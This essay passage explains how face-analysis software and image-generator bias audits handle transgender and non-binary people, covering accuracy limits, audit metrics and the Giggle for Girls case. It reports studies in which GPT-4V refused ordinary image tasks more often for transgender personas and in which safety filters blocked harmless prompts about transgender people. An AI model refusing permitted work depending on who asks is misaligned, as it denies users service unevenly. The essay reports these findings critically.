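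If the services tracked sex recorded at birth, they should have labelled transgender women "female" about as rarely as people under #man, who got that label 2.4 per cent of the time. If they tracked gender identity, the rate should have been close to that for people under #woman.

| Share labelled "female" | Expected if the software tracks sex | Expected if it tracks identity | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
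| #transwoman | 2.4% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 98.3% | 2.4% | 29.5% |

Both predictions are wrong, but the one based on sex is much further off, since the services labelled most transgender women "female" and most transgender men "male". The one based on identity fails because it does not account for the gaps of 11 and 27 points between transgender people and others.

Appearance explains both results. Many transgender people look like other people of their gender because of hormones, clothes, hair or make-up, but some do not. A program that classifies faces by appearance would give the first group labels that match their gender identity and the second group labels that match their sex, without detecting identity or sex.

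Facial surgery offers a stricter test, because it changes a person's face but not their identity or the sex recorded at birth. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a medical review, describes a study in which neural networks misclassified about half of the photographs of transgender women taken before surgery. The networks labelled 97 per cent of the photographs taken afterwards "female", about the same as for cisgender women. Women who seek this surgery are probably misgendered more often than most transgender women, so the figure from before surgery should not be generalised to the whole group. Hair and make-up may also have changed between the photographs. Still, such a large change in the labels is what one would expect from software that responds to appearance.

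The software's results for transgender women are a poor fit for the "sex" reading, even if its supporters reply that the software detects sex imperfectly and that hormones and surgery can cause errors. A detector of sex that is wrong about 87 per cent of transgender women does worse on them than random guessing. For most people, describing the software as an imperfect detector of sex does no harm. A typical man's sex, identity and appearance all predict the label "male", so accuracy on such men cannot show which one the software responds to.

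Amazon's description of its Rekognition software fits the evidence better. AWS tells developers that Rekognition predicts gender from how a face looks in a particular image and is not designed to categorise gender identity. AWS gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label female.

### Why a face cannot settle identity

Identical twins, one a man and the other non-binary, could have the same haircut and shirt and look the same in their passport photographs. A program that has only those photographs would have to give both twins the same label, so at least one label would be wrong. Training it on more pictures would not help, because the photographs don't show the difference in the twins' genders.

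The same reasoning sets a ceiling for any group of people who look alike. For people with appearance x, the highest possible accuracy is

best accuracy(x) = the largest value of P(g | x) over all genders g

where P(g | x) is the share of people with that appearance whose gender is g. If 1,000 people look like Robin, and 995 of them are men and five are non-binary, the best strategy is to answer "man" every time. This gives an accuracy of 99.5 per cent, and a wrong answer for all five non-binary people.

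A person's appearance can also change while their identity stays the same. Wu and colleagues cite research in which some non-binary people presented as more masculine or more feminine to suit the people they were with. A program could therefore label the same person "male" in one photo and "female" in another.

The four commercial services gave the expected label to about 98 per cent of the photographs under #man and #woman, so appearance evidently carries a lot of information about gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti conclude that gender cannot be inferred from observable features, and Google used almost the same words when it removed gender labels from its image service, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*. Taken literally, that claim is too strong. But the exceptions cannot be identified from appearance, so a user who sees only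 the label "man" cannot tell whether it belongs to one of the 995 men or to Robin.

### When average accuracy is enough

Some users of this software do not need to know each person's gender. AWS recommends its gender predictions for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of women among a social media platform's users, and advises against using them for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services.

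This is a good defence where the errors roughly cancel out. Let s be the true share of women, t the share of women whom the program labels "female", and f the share of men whom it labels "female". Then

measured share of women = t × s + f × (1 − s)

With the Instagram averages, t is 0.983 and f is 0.024. If half the users are women, the program labels 50.35 per cent of users as women, which is close enough for most purposes. If 1 per cent of the women and 1 per cent of the men are transgender, and the program mislabels them at the Instagram rates, the result changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A company could therefore have accurate overall statistics and never notice that its software mislabels almost a third of transgender men.

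Lopsided errors are more damaging. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's service labelled 65.3 per cent of darker-skinned women and 12 per cent of darker-skinned men "female". In a darker-skinned population that was half women, it would have given their share as about 39 per cent. Anyone who knows t and f can correct this by rearranging the formula:

s = (measured share − f) / (t − f)

In this example, the correction gives (0.3865 − 0.12) / (0.653 − 0.12) = 0.5, the true share. It works only if t and f come from people and pictures similar to those being measured. This also matters for audits that use such software to count men and women in generated images. No correction can recover the share of non-binary people, because the program has no label for them.

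Researchers have not always been this careful. Keyes found 12 studies of human behaviour, mostly on social networks, that used gender recognition as a tool. None mentioned transgender people or discussed what the software's two categories left out. One compared the labels with how users described themselves on Twitter. Of 2,433 users whose profiles included words such as "wife" or "mother", the software labelled 82 per cent female. Profile pictures are harder to classify than official portraits, and some may have shown somebody else, but an error rate of 18 per cent is large enough to distort a comparison between women and men.

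### Why a third label does not solve the problem

Two labels leave out non-binary people, so Wu and colleagues tried adding a third. They collected 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures from a Wikipedia list of people with non-binary identities, and 12,000 pictures of 168 other people, chosen to be racially varied and to include LGBTQ people. Their original two-label network was 94.37 per cent accurate on a standard test. On the new pictures, its accuracy was 51.67 per cent overall and 0 per cent for the non-binary group, because it had no label for them.

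They then trained several networks with a "non-binary" label and combined them. The best combination was 90.39 per cent accurate overall and 91.97 per cent accurate on the non-binary group, higher than on women or men.

This result may not refute the argument about twins, because the program may have learned something other than non-binary identity. The 67 people had an average of about 30 pictures each. Wu and colleagues divided the pictures into sets for training, checking and testing, but do not say that they kept each person's pictures in a single set. If they divided the pictures at random, nearly everyone in the test set was also in the training set, and the network could have succeeded by recognising individuals.

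The list is also an odd sample because it includes drag performers such as Courtney Act and Adore Delano, whose stage make-up is unlike what most non-binary people wear to work. A network could learn to associate "non-binary" with heavy make-up or publicity photographs. It would then probably label Robin, who has short hair and wears jeans, as a man. It might well label a cisgender woman in theatrical make-up as non-binary, so adding the new label would move some of the misgendering from one group to another.

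Even a much better classifier would have trouble identifying non-binary people because they are a small minority. In a population of 10,000 that includes 100 non-binary people, a program that correctly labels 92 per cent of them and wrongly applies the label to 5 per cent of everyone else would label 587 people non-binary. Only 92 of those people, or 16 per cent, would be non-binary.

Wu and colleagues themselves write that gender identity is not necessarily tied to physical appearance. They propose replacing the labels with a scale from femininity to masculinity. Such a scale could usefully describe how someone looks, but it would put Robin and a cisgender man with the same haircut at the same point.

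Scheuerman and colleagues prefer to avoid labelling gender where possible and to label visible things instead, such as a beard, make-up or a dress. They point out that this would often suit customers better. A cosmetics advertiser, for example, wants to reach people who wear make-up, and "female" is only a rough substitute for that. A "beard" label is also easier to check than a gender label, because anyone can look at the picture.

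### Current vision-language models

The Instagram results describe commercial services as they were in 2019. Newer vision-language models can also guess a person's gender from a picture, but there seem to be almost no published figures on their accuracy for people who have said they are transgender or non-binary. The closest is the test of CLIP described earlier, which used people's stated pronouns. But CLIP is an older model, and few people in the test used pronouns other than "she" or "he".

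Recent studies mostly use two gender groups. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle pictures, sound and text. Its prompt for the first Casual Conversations collection limited the models to "male" or "female", although the collection's participants could also answer "other". Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, used 220 photographs of faces, divided by perceived gender, to test which kinds of work a model associates with women and men. Marin-Llobet and colleagues had a model generate their pictures of faceless workers, so the answers could not be checked against a real person's identity.

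*Refusal as Silence* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included transgender and non-binary people, but only as personas asking GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, about pictures. The pictures and the task stayed the same while the persona's gender varied. In an earlier version (2024), the researchers asked the model to sort 630 pictures into male and female, and it refused far more often when the persona was transgender. When they asked which features of a picture suggested "female", it refused about a third of the time for white, Asian and Hispanic transgender personas. It also refused this question more often when the prompt had no persona.

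The model can refuse to answer, whereas older classifiers had to return one of two labels for every face they found. But in this study the refusals depended on who seemed to be asking, and they don't show whether the model would have correctly labelled a transgender man in one of the pictures.

Newer models may well make fewer mistakes on transgender men than the 2019 services did, especially if their training data included more transgender men. They would still fail on the twins if given only their faces. Some pictures, however, contain more than a face. Scheuerman and colleagues describe an agender person in a T-shirt that read "not cis". Three services labelled the person male, and Amazon's labelled them female. A vision-language model that can read the shirt has better evidence than any of those classifiers used, because the words are the person's own statement.

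## How image generators are audited by counting men and women

Researchers who study bias in text-to-image models also rely on software that guesses gender. A generator can produce thousands of pictures of surgeons in a day, and few people want to label them by hand, so a program counts how many look like women. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) lists 22 tests of these models. Sixteen of them measure gender by the figures' appearance, and most studies allow only two answers.

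### The female ratio

In the usual audit, a researcher writes a prompt that names no gender, such as "a person working as a carpenter", and generates many pictures from it. A program labels each figure "female" or "male", and the researcher calculates

female ratio = F / (F + M)

where F is the number of pictures labelled female and M the number labelled male. The researcher then compares the ratio with 0.5, or with the real share of women among carpenters.

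These audits keep finding large imbalances. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six generators on five hospital jobs, with 100 pictures for each combination of job and portrait style. Every generator drew nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men. *Beyond Content* (2025) found that the balance can also depend heavily on the language of the prompt. For personal traits whose French names are grammatically masculine, 20 per cent of the people the generator Flux drew were men when the prompt was in English, and 87 per cent when it was in French. The paper's results table has columns only for men and women.

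The calculation excludes any depicted person whom the program labels neither female nor male. Suppose three generators each produce 200 pictures from the same prompt (the numbers are invented).

| Generator | Female | Male | Neither | Female ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 120 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 48 | 72 | 80 | 0.40 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 150 | 0.40 |

Generator C draws people whom the program can't classify three-quarters of the time, and A never does. The ratio is the same for both.

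### Three million pictures

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran this audit on a far larger scale in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They wrote 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, each in five wordings ("a person", "someone", "a colleague" and so on). Five generators, all versions of Flux or Stable Diffusion, each produced 40 images per wording, 3,217,000 in total.

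A program located the people and cropped the picture around each one, so that a kitchen or a workshop in the background would not influence the label. The vision-language model InternVL2-8B then labelled each person "female", "male" or "unclear/cannot tell". The researchers discarded pictures without people, pictures that showed both a man and a woman, and 302,829 pictures in which nobody's gender was clear. If fewer than 100 of a generator's 200 pictures for a prompt remained, they dropped that prompt for that generator. This left 2,293,295 pictures, or 71 per cent.

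The results are strong evidence that image generators stereotype men and women. The average female ratio was 88 per cent for baby care and 3 per cent for mowing the lawn, and 96 per cent for nursing jobs and 1 per cent for construction jobs. For occupations where most American workers are men, every generator exaggerated the male majority much more often than it reduced it. The usual audits mostly cover occupations, so they are less likely to find stereotypes about activities and places.

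But the filtering rules give ambiguous figures almost no influence. The study would drop Generator C for this prompt because only 50 of its 200 pictures are usable. A picture of a man beside someone whose gender is "unclear" counts as male. If a generator produced many more androgynous people from one year to the next, the main effect on the audit would be a smaller sample.

### 332 figures out of 5.7 million

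Girrbach and colleagues give two reasons for using only two genders. They argue that current generators do not draw features that clearly indicate a non-binary gender, and that the models used for labelling rarely consider the option. To check the labelling model, they added "nonbinary" to its list of answers and ran it again. InternVL2-8B chose that answer for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about one in 17,000. (There are more figures than pictures because many pictures show several people.)

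It is tempting to read this as a measure of how rarely the generators draw non-binary people. But the count depends on three unknown quantities:

share labelled "nonbinary" = d × h + (1 − d) × e

Here d is the share of figures that the generators drew as non-binary, h is the chance that the labelling model recognises such a figure, and e is the chance that it wrongly labels any other figure non-binary. The experiment gives only the total, 0.00585 per cent, which very different combinations of d, h and e can produce.

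| Drawn as non-binary (d) | Recognised (h) | Wrongly labelled (e) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00585% | 100% | 0% | The generators almost never draw non-binary people |
| 1% | 0.585% | 0% | They often do, and the labelling model almost never uses the label |
| 0% | – | 0.00585% | They never do, and all 332 labels are mistakes |

Separating these explanations would require pictures for which "nonbinary" was known to be the right answer. The check of InternVL2-8B included none. The model's answers matched those of human annotators on 228 of 229 single-person photographs from VISOGENDER, but that dataset labels everyone as "his" or "her".

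There is also a problem with d itself. A generated figure has no gender identity, so "drawn as non-binary" can mean only that the prompt asked for a non-binary person or that the figure looks androgynous. None of the 3,217 prompts asked for a non-binary person, so the phrase can refer only to looking androgynous, and many non-binary people don't.

Girrbach and colleagues worried that their filter had removed non-binary figures, so they inspected a sample of the pictures discarded as unclear. They found people who were blurred, distant or covered up, along with infants, isolated body parts and non-human creatures. This is some evidence that the filter had not discarded many clearly visible androgynous people. But a figure who looked like Robin, the non-binary person with short hair and jeans, would have been labelled "male", and no inspection of the pictures could have shown that the figure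 was non-binary.

### How well the programs count men and women

An audit of this kind can also go wrong on its own terms, if the program miscounts the men and women. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, tested seven programs against human judgement. They used 100 prompts, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer", and had three generators draw 20 pictures for each. Two people labelled all 6,000 pictures. The researchers then calculated a bias score for each generator:

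bias score = the average of |M − F| / (M + F) over all prompts

A score of 0 means that every prompt produced as many men as women, and 1 means that every prompt produced only men or only women. Based on the human labels, the scores were 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike Photoreal. The table compares the programs, and its last column uses Dreamlike because it had the largest errors. "Clear" pictures are those where the two labelers could decide on a gender.

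| Program | Clear pictures kept | Correct labels among those kept | Error in Dreamlike's bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 95.5% | −4.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 94.0% | −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 95.8% | −5.6% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 91.6% | −5.9% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 78.3% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 96.6% | +4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.2% | +27.0% |

CLIP-Prob gave the most accurate labels but the worst estimate of bias. It discards every picture on which its confidence is below 90 per cent, and this removed four-fifths of the clear pictures. The error was large enough to make Dreamlike, the least biased of the three generators, appear more biased than Stable Diffusion 3.

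Lyu and colleagues blame the discarding of pictures. One likely reason it distorts the results so much is that CLIP-Prob kept only three or four pictures per prompt, and small samples are often lopsided by chance. A generator that drew men and women equally often would have an average bias score of 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt, but 0.38 with four. The pictures that pass a strict confidence test may also show the most conventional-looking men and women, which would bias the sample further.

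CLIP-Uncertain compares each picture with descriptions of someone who looks like a man, someone who looks like a woman and "a person with an uncertain gender", and discards those that fit the last one best. It discarded a third of the clear pictures. Among those it kept, it labelled 96 per cent of the men correctly but only 37 per cent of the women. The third option may not be the only cause of these results, because the other descriptions are also worded differently from those used with plain CLIP. But adding a third option doesn't guarantee a better count.

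The researchers built a better program by combining existing ones. It discards pictures without a clear face or with several prominent people, crops the rest around the person, and uses CLIP to label them. Its bias scores were within 1.3 per cent of the human ones for all three generators. Software can evidently count men and women in generated pictures well if it handles unusable pictures sensibly.

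Those human labels have a gap too, because the published results include no share for "Others", which annotators could choose for cases such as non-binary gender. The reported shares of 63.50 per cent male, 24.02 per cent female and 12.48 per cent "low-quality" already add up to 100. Pictures also went into the low-quality group if the two annotators could not agree on the person's gender, so a sharp, well-lit portrait of an androgynous person could be counted as defective, along with pictures that show someone's back.

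Lyu and colleagues say they used only two genders because the programs they tested support only two. Girrbach and colleagues cite the usual behaviour of labelling models as one reason for doing the same. Both limits come from the software, whose developers mostly took the two categories from older photograph collections that had only two gender labels.

### Whether it matters that nobody in the picture is real

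Girrbach and colleagues accept that gender is not always visible and that real people should state their own. They consider labeling generated figures more acceptable because there is no real person to misidentify.

This is a good argument about misgendering, because an invented surgeon has no gender identity for a label to contradict. Perceived gender is also the right thing to measure here, because a picture in a careers brochure affects readers through what they see, and they will see a man or a woman whether or not a researcher labels the picture. Without such labels, researchers would not have found the 1 per cent figure for construction jobs.

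Annotators also labelled real people, judging by eye the gender of the workers in the 229 photographs used to check InternVL2-8B. A program that infers gender well from generated portraits will also work on passport photographs, so improving it for an audit improves it for other uses.

A broader objection is that the audit assumes everyone's gender is visible and is either male or female. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, call the approach "fundamentally inappropriate" because nobody should determine or predict a person's gender from appearance alone. Lyu and colleagues themselves warn that a binary framework risks marginalising non-binary people. Someone who uses "man" and "woman" to mean the two sexes will not share this concern, and could add that most people's sex is easy to see.

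Even that reader has reason to be uneasy about the ratio, because developers may use it as a target. Suppose a developer wants more women among the surgeons and adds photographs of women like Ruth, who has short hair and wears no make-up, to the training data. The generator begins to draw surgeons who look like her. If the program labels most of them "male", the ratio hardly changes, whereas surgeons with long hair and lipstick would raise it at once. The developer could therefore reach a perfect 0.5 by narrowing the range of women that the generator draws, which the ratio does not measure.

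### Comparing pictures without labelling them

*Stable Bias*, which Luccioni and colleagues published in 2023, takes a different approach. A program converts each picture into a vector and groups similar pictures into clusters, without deciding who is a man or a woman. Researchers can then check whether pictures of nurses and surgeons fall into the same clusters. One simple measure of the difference is

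distance = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all clusters

where p is the share of nurse pictures in a cluster and q is the share of surgeon pictures. If the shares in three clusters are 70, 20 and 10 per cent for nurses and 10, 30 and 60 per cent for surgeons (invented figures), the distance is 0.6. A distance of 0 would mean that the two sets are spread identically, and 1 that they have no cluster in common.

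However, 0.6 could have little to do with gender. The nurses might be in blue uniforms and the surgeons in green ones, or the surgeons might be older. To interpret the clusters, someone has to either compare them with pictures from prompts that name a gender or look at them and describe one as "mostly women", which brings back labels, though for groups instead of individuals. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia count *Stable Bias* among the few studies that go beyond two genders, but they also list question-answering and captioning models among its methods, so it did not avoid labels entirely. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)*, object that the *Stable Bias* tool is useful for exploring pictures but does not give a quantitative measure of bias.

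Zhang and colleagues count clothes. They put the gender in the prompt, as in "A woman sitting at a table" and "A man sitting at a table", and asked three people about each picture whether they could see, for example, a person in a dress. They did this for 15 items of clothing in 16 situations. Their score, GEP (for "gender presentation differences"), is

GEP = (1/n) × the sum of |f(woman) − f(man)| over all n items

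where f is the share of pictures in which the item appears. If dresses appear in 30 per cent of the pictures of women and none of those of men, and suits in 5 and 25 per cent, the differences are 0.30 and 0.20 and the GEP is 0.25.

| Generator | GEP, no clothes in the prompt | GEP, clothes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 |

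When the prompt specified the clothes, all three generators failed to draw men in dresses, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion had trouble drawing women in ties. An audit of the female ratio could not have found these failures, which directly concern gender-nonconforming people. CogView2's score of 0.02 is less impressive than it looks, because the people it drew had few recognisable clothes.

Zhang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a lawyer" with those of "a male lawyer" and "a female lawyer", checking for suits, shirts, ties and glasses. The pictures of "a lawyer" were closer to those of male lawyers (a difference of 0.13) than to those of female lawyers (0.35). Because the gender comes from the prompt, this method can't measure how many of a generator's lawyers are women.

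The choice of items limits the method. Two sets of pictures could have identical clothes but very different postures, ages or bodies. There is also no obvious target, since nobody knows how often men and women wear each item in such situations, and the researchers deliberately speak of differences instead of bias. They used only "a man" and "a woman", but the formula would also work with "a non-binary person" in place of either phrase, and no program would have to recognise a non-binary person in the pictures.

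### Scoring with non-binary terms

Mandal and colleagues set out to include non-binary people in the score itself. They started from their earlier measure, MCAS, which adapts the word-association test WEAT to pictures. MCAS uses CLIP to convert words and pictures into vectors, then scores an occupation against male and female examples in the same way as WEAT. The occupation and the genders can each be represented by words or pictures, which gives four combinations, and MCAS is the sum of their scores. A positive total means an association with men, and a negative total means an association with women.

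The extended version, xMCAS, adds a second axis at right angles to the first, for similarity to non-binary examples. For an occupation x, the result has two parts, the MCAS score and an angle θ:

tan θ = cos(NB, x) / (1 − |MCAS|)

where NB stands for the non-binary examples. A balanced occupation would have an MCAS of 0 and a cosine of one-third, so θ would be about 0.32 radians. A single combined score gives the distance from this balanced point. Mandal and colleagues also added a small correction of 0.0227 to the formula for θ, because the non-binary examples turned out to resemble the female ones.

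They applied xMCAS to 1,504 pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. These are some of the results for DALL-E 2.

| Prompt | MCAS | θ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Nurse | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Housekeeper | −0.13 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Lathe | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The MCAS column shows the familiar stereotypes. In both generators, stereotypically female subjects were further from the balanced point than stereotypically male ones. For DALL-E 2, the average distance was 0.58 for female-stereotyped subjects and 0.49 for male-stereotyped ones.

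The angles are much harder to interpret. All 22 subjects in the published table, including the CEO and the lathe, have an angle above 0.32, which by the paper's own standard means they are too closely associated with non-binary people. More probably, the two axes measure different kinds of thing. MCAS subtracts one cosine from another, which cancels out any resemblance a picture has to people in general, but the non-binary axis uses a single cosine. The angle may therefore mostly reflect how much a picture resembles a portrait, which would explain why it is lower for the lathe than for the CEO.

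The distances are also puzzling. A CEO with an MCAS of 0.08 and an angle of 0.46 should be about 0.15 from the balanced point, but the table gives 0.50, so the calculation must use something that isn't in the printed definition.

A deeper problem is that the non-binary pictures came from the generators under test. Mandal and colleagues had ten words for men, ten for women and one phrase, "non-binary person", for everyone else. Generating the pictures had an advantage, because the prompt supplied the gender and nobody had to judge it from a face. But the researchers noticed that these pictures were stereotyped and looked rather feminine. An occupation therefore scores as close to non-binary people if its pictures resemble the generator's stereotype of them, which Robin may not resemble at all.

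### When the prompt names a transgender or non-binary person

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, studied stereotypes in generated images by combining words such as "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "cisgender" with ten templates. Some templates produced bare phrases like "A transgender person", and others imitated commercial uses, such as a person at a corporate event. DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated four pictures for each of 231 prompts. Six annotators examined 984 of the pictures. They recorded whether each looked like a photograph and whether it contained nudity, flags, text or symbols, but did not have to guess anyone's gender.

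Twelve per cent of the pictures for transgender terms contained real or implied nudity, as did 14 per cent of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous people in North America use. Both shares were significantly higher than for ordinary words such as "woman" and "man". The share for explicitly cisgender terms was also fairly high, at 8 per cent, and the researchers suggest that the letters "gender" may have been partly responsible. If so, some of the nudity came from the wording of the terms rather than from what the generators had learned about transgender people.

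The pictures for "two-spirit" were the least realistic, often showing cartoon-like pairs of people in imitation traditional dress. Flags appeared in 18 per cent of the pictures for "queer". Text or symbols appeared in 28 per cent of the pictures for non-binary terms. The difference from the ordinary words was only just significant (p = 0.038) and could be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made. Most of the pictures showed only white people.

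Safety filters also blocked requests for pictures of transgender people more often than requests for pictures of men or women. DALL-E 2 rejected some prompts about a smiling transgender person stroking a dog, apparently because of the word "stroking", but accepted the same prompt for "man" and "woman". Stable Diffusion replaced pictures it classified as indecent with black squares, most often for "transgender", yet it still produced explicit images that ordinary prompts hadn't asked for.

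Ungless and colleagues also asked 35 people who were not cisgender, all with some knowledge of AI, to rate seven possible remedies. The respondents disliked having the generator ignore words such as "transgender", and also disliked warnings on the pictures. In four longer interviews, participants explained that warnings could lead people to associate their community with offensive material. By far the most popular remedy was to train on more pictures of people like them, although some respondents worried about the safety of a labelled collection. Thirty of the 35 respondents were white, and none of the four interviewees was a transgender woman, although the sexualised pictures affect transgender women in particular.

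The respondents disliked generators ignoring the word "transgender", but a good picture of Daniel, the bearded transgender man, looks like a picture of any other man with a beard. Only many pictures could show whether the generator had followed the word or ignored it. A generator that ignored it would draw the same range of people as it does for "a man", and Lewis, with his long hair and blouse, would probably never be among them. Ungless and colleagues make a similar argument about transgender women, whom the generators often drew with masculine features. Such features are not a mistake in any one picture, but they suggest a stereotype if every picture has them.

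All these results describe generators from 2022, and newer ones may well do better. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues were still calling for research on how generators portray non-binary people when the prompt mentions them.

Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested much newer models, including GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Each prompt describes two people without saying which one does something, such as failing at a task. The researchers recorded whether the generator gave that role to the person a stereotype would suggest. On average, the commercial models followed the stereotype in 25.9 per cent of single photographs. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for four-panel comics, where captions and speech bubbles often made the stereotype explicit. A test that uses only portraits,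 like most of those above, could therefore underestimate the stereotypes a generator has learned.

Two older open models, Flux and Stable Diffusion XL, scored near zero, but mainly because they failed to follow the prompts. The overall figures combine seven kinds of bias, including gender, age, religion and disability, so they do not show how current generators treat transgender or non-binary characters. The design could include a prompt about a non-binary surgeon and a male colleague, one of whom has made a mistake, without any change to the scoring.

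## What happens when a guessed gender decides how a person is treated

Mislabelling the gender of a surgeon in a generated image doesn't harm the person shown, because that person doesn't exist. But similar software can classify real people, such as customers, travellers or people signing up for an app, and someone may then act on the label. Keyes lists advertising, data analysis and physical access control among the proposed uses of automatic gender recognition. Depending on the use, the same mistake might show someone an irrelevant advertisement or deny them entry.

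### How a guess turns into harm

The most common result is probably the wrong form of address. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59 per cent of non-binary respondents said that people misgendered them every day, as did 25 per cent of transgender men and women. They also cite research linking misgendering with depression and constant watchfulness. A screen that greets people as "sir" or "madam" would add to this misgendering. Ruth, the short-haired cisgender woman whom strangers take for a man, would be greeted as "sir" too.

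A wrong guess can also deprive someone of a service. Quaresmini and Zanotti imagine a machine that uses the software to offer women cheaper bus tickets on 8 March, much like Berlin's *Frauenticket* ("women's ticket"). If the software classified a transgender woman as a man, she would pay the full fare. So would Ruth, and neither could easily challenge the mistake at a ticket machine.

Even a correct guess can expose someone as transgender. If a camera at a clinic's reception labels Daniel, the bearded transgender man, "male" but his insurance record still lists him as "female", a clerk who sees the mismatch could infer that he is transgender, even though he had not chosen to share that.

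Ordinary paperwork can do the same. In September 2026, a tribunal in New South Wales awarded A$35,000 to a health worker who had been asked for any previous names when applying for a transfer. The worker's old names were typically female and the new ones typically male, and the person asking was going to sit on the interview panel. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) argues that the tribunal was wrong to call this indirect discrimination.

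Pressure to look conventional is the hardest harm to measure. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, interviewed a transgender man who chose camera angles that made his jaw look more masculine, and another participant who wore longer clothes or leaned forward to hide his chest. Both did this because of other people, but they expected software to reinforce the same standards. If Ruth grew her hair to get through an automatic gate, the gate's accuracy would rise and its developers would not know why.

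### What 13 transgender people thought of the software

Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 transgender people about automatic gender recognition, because earlier research had mostly treated transgender people's faces as a problem for accuracy. They recruited participants through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres. Five participants described themselves as non-binary, and three worked in technology. The phone interviews averaged about 85 minutes. The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robots, choosing examples that were neither obviously good nor obviously bad.

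All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people the software would classify. One hoped that designers might eventually deal with the drawbacks, though not in the political climate of the time.

Seven of them thought a mistake by a computer would be worse than one by a person, three thought it would be about the same and three thought it would be better. Some of the seven said a computer seems objective, so its judgment would be harder to dismiss. Others pointed out that you can correct a person. One of those who would mind less said she would think the machine was stupid and blame its designers.

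The participants feared harms much more serious than embarrassment. One imagined detectors at the doors of public toilets in states that restrict who can use them. Another said that people often accuse transgender users of posing as somebody else online, and worried that software would flag these users as frauds. A participant who worked in technology expected systems with only two gender labels to favour transgender people who look conventionally male or female.

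Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are, and people recruited through community groups may be more worried than those who avoid such groups. Most of the scenarios were hypothetical, so the interviews are evidence of how the software could do harm rather than of how often it does. But one participant recalled an advertising screen that crashed and revealed a program estimating the age and gender of passers-by. Three years after the interviews were published, a women-only app in Australia removed a transgender woman because of how she looked in a selfie.

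### Giggle for Girls and its selfie check

Giggle for Girls was a social app where women could look for friends, flatmates, work and, in a section for lesbians, dates. To join, a user gave a phone number and uploaded a selfie. Software from Kairos, one of the companies whose gender labels Scheuerman and colleagues had examined, then decided whether the face looked female.

The app's founder, Sall Grover, had a practical reason to check applicants' gender. The trial judgment in *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024) records her evidence that the app received over 5,000 unwelcome applications soon after its test version came out in February 2020. She judged from the selfies that these came from men, and said similar waves arrived about every three weeks. The Kairos check was not yet running, and several men got in.

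Grover later set the software to an accuracy of 94 per cent. She said she chose this level so that a poor photograph would be less likely to keep a woman out, while most men would still fail. If 94 per cent meant that the software turned away 94 of every 100 men, 300 men in a wave of 5,000 would still get onto the app. Grover, her mother and a friend therefore took turns checking the selfies the software had accepted.

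The arrangement for people the software rejected was much weaker. They saw a message asking them to try again, and Giggle received no notification. Some sent emails, and Grover said she would look at their pictures and admit anyone who appeared female. But she also said that men could send hundreds or thousands of emails, and that Giggle routinely deleted these or left them unread. If the software had rejected Ruth, Giggle could easily have deleted her complaint or left it unread too.

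### What the software did and what people decided

Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman who has lived as a woman since about 2017. She had gender-affirming surgery in 2019, and her Queensland birth certificate has recorded her sex as female since September 2020. She joined Giggle in February 2021, read some posts over the following months and lost interest because she found few people to connect with. In about September, she discovered that she could no longer post or comment.

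| When | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The Kairos software, from her selfie | Tickle could use the app |
| September or early October 2021 | Most probably Grover, from the same selfie | Tickle lost access |
| October 2021 | Grover, after emails and calls from Tickle | Tickle did not get her access back |

Bromwich thought a backlog probably explained the seven-month gap, since between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join. Grover did not remember removing Tickle, but accepted that she would have done so after looking at the photograph and deciding it showed a man.

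When Tickle emailed in October, Grover apologised and offered to look into the problem herself. After Tickle called and texted, Grover looked up the number, told her father that a man had called her, and blocked the number.

The software and Grover classified the same picture differently. The software's label, unlike Grover's, matched Tickle's identity and her birth certificate. One picture is almost no evidence of which is more reliable in general, but the case casts some doubt on the common idea that a human check makes an automated decision safe. *Not a giggling matter*, a commentary by the law firm Sparke Helmore, calls the case a cautionary tale for companies that treat a "human in the loop" as a "compliance talisman".

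### From indirect to direct discrimination

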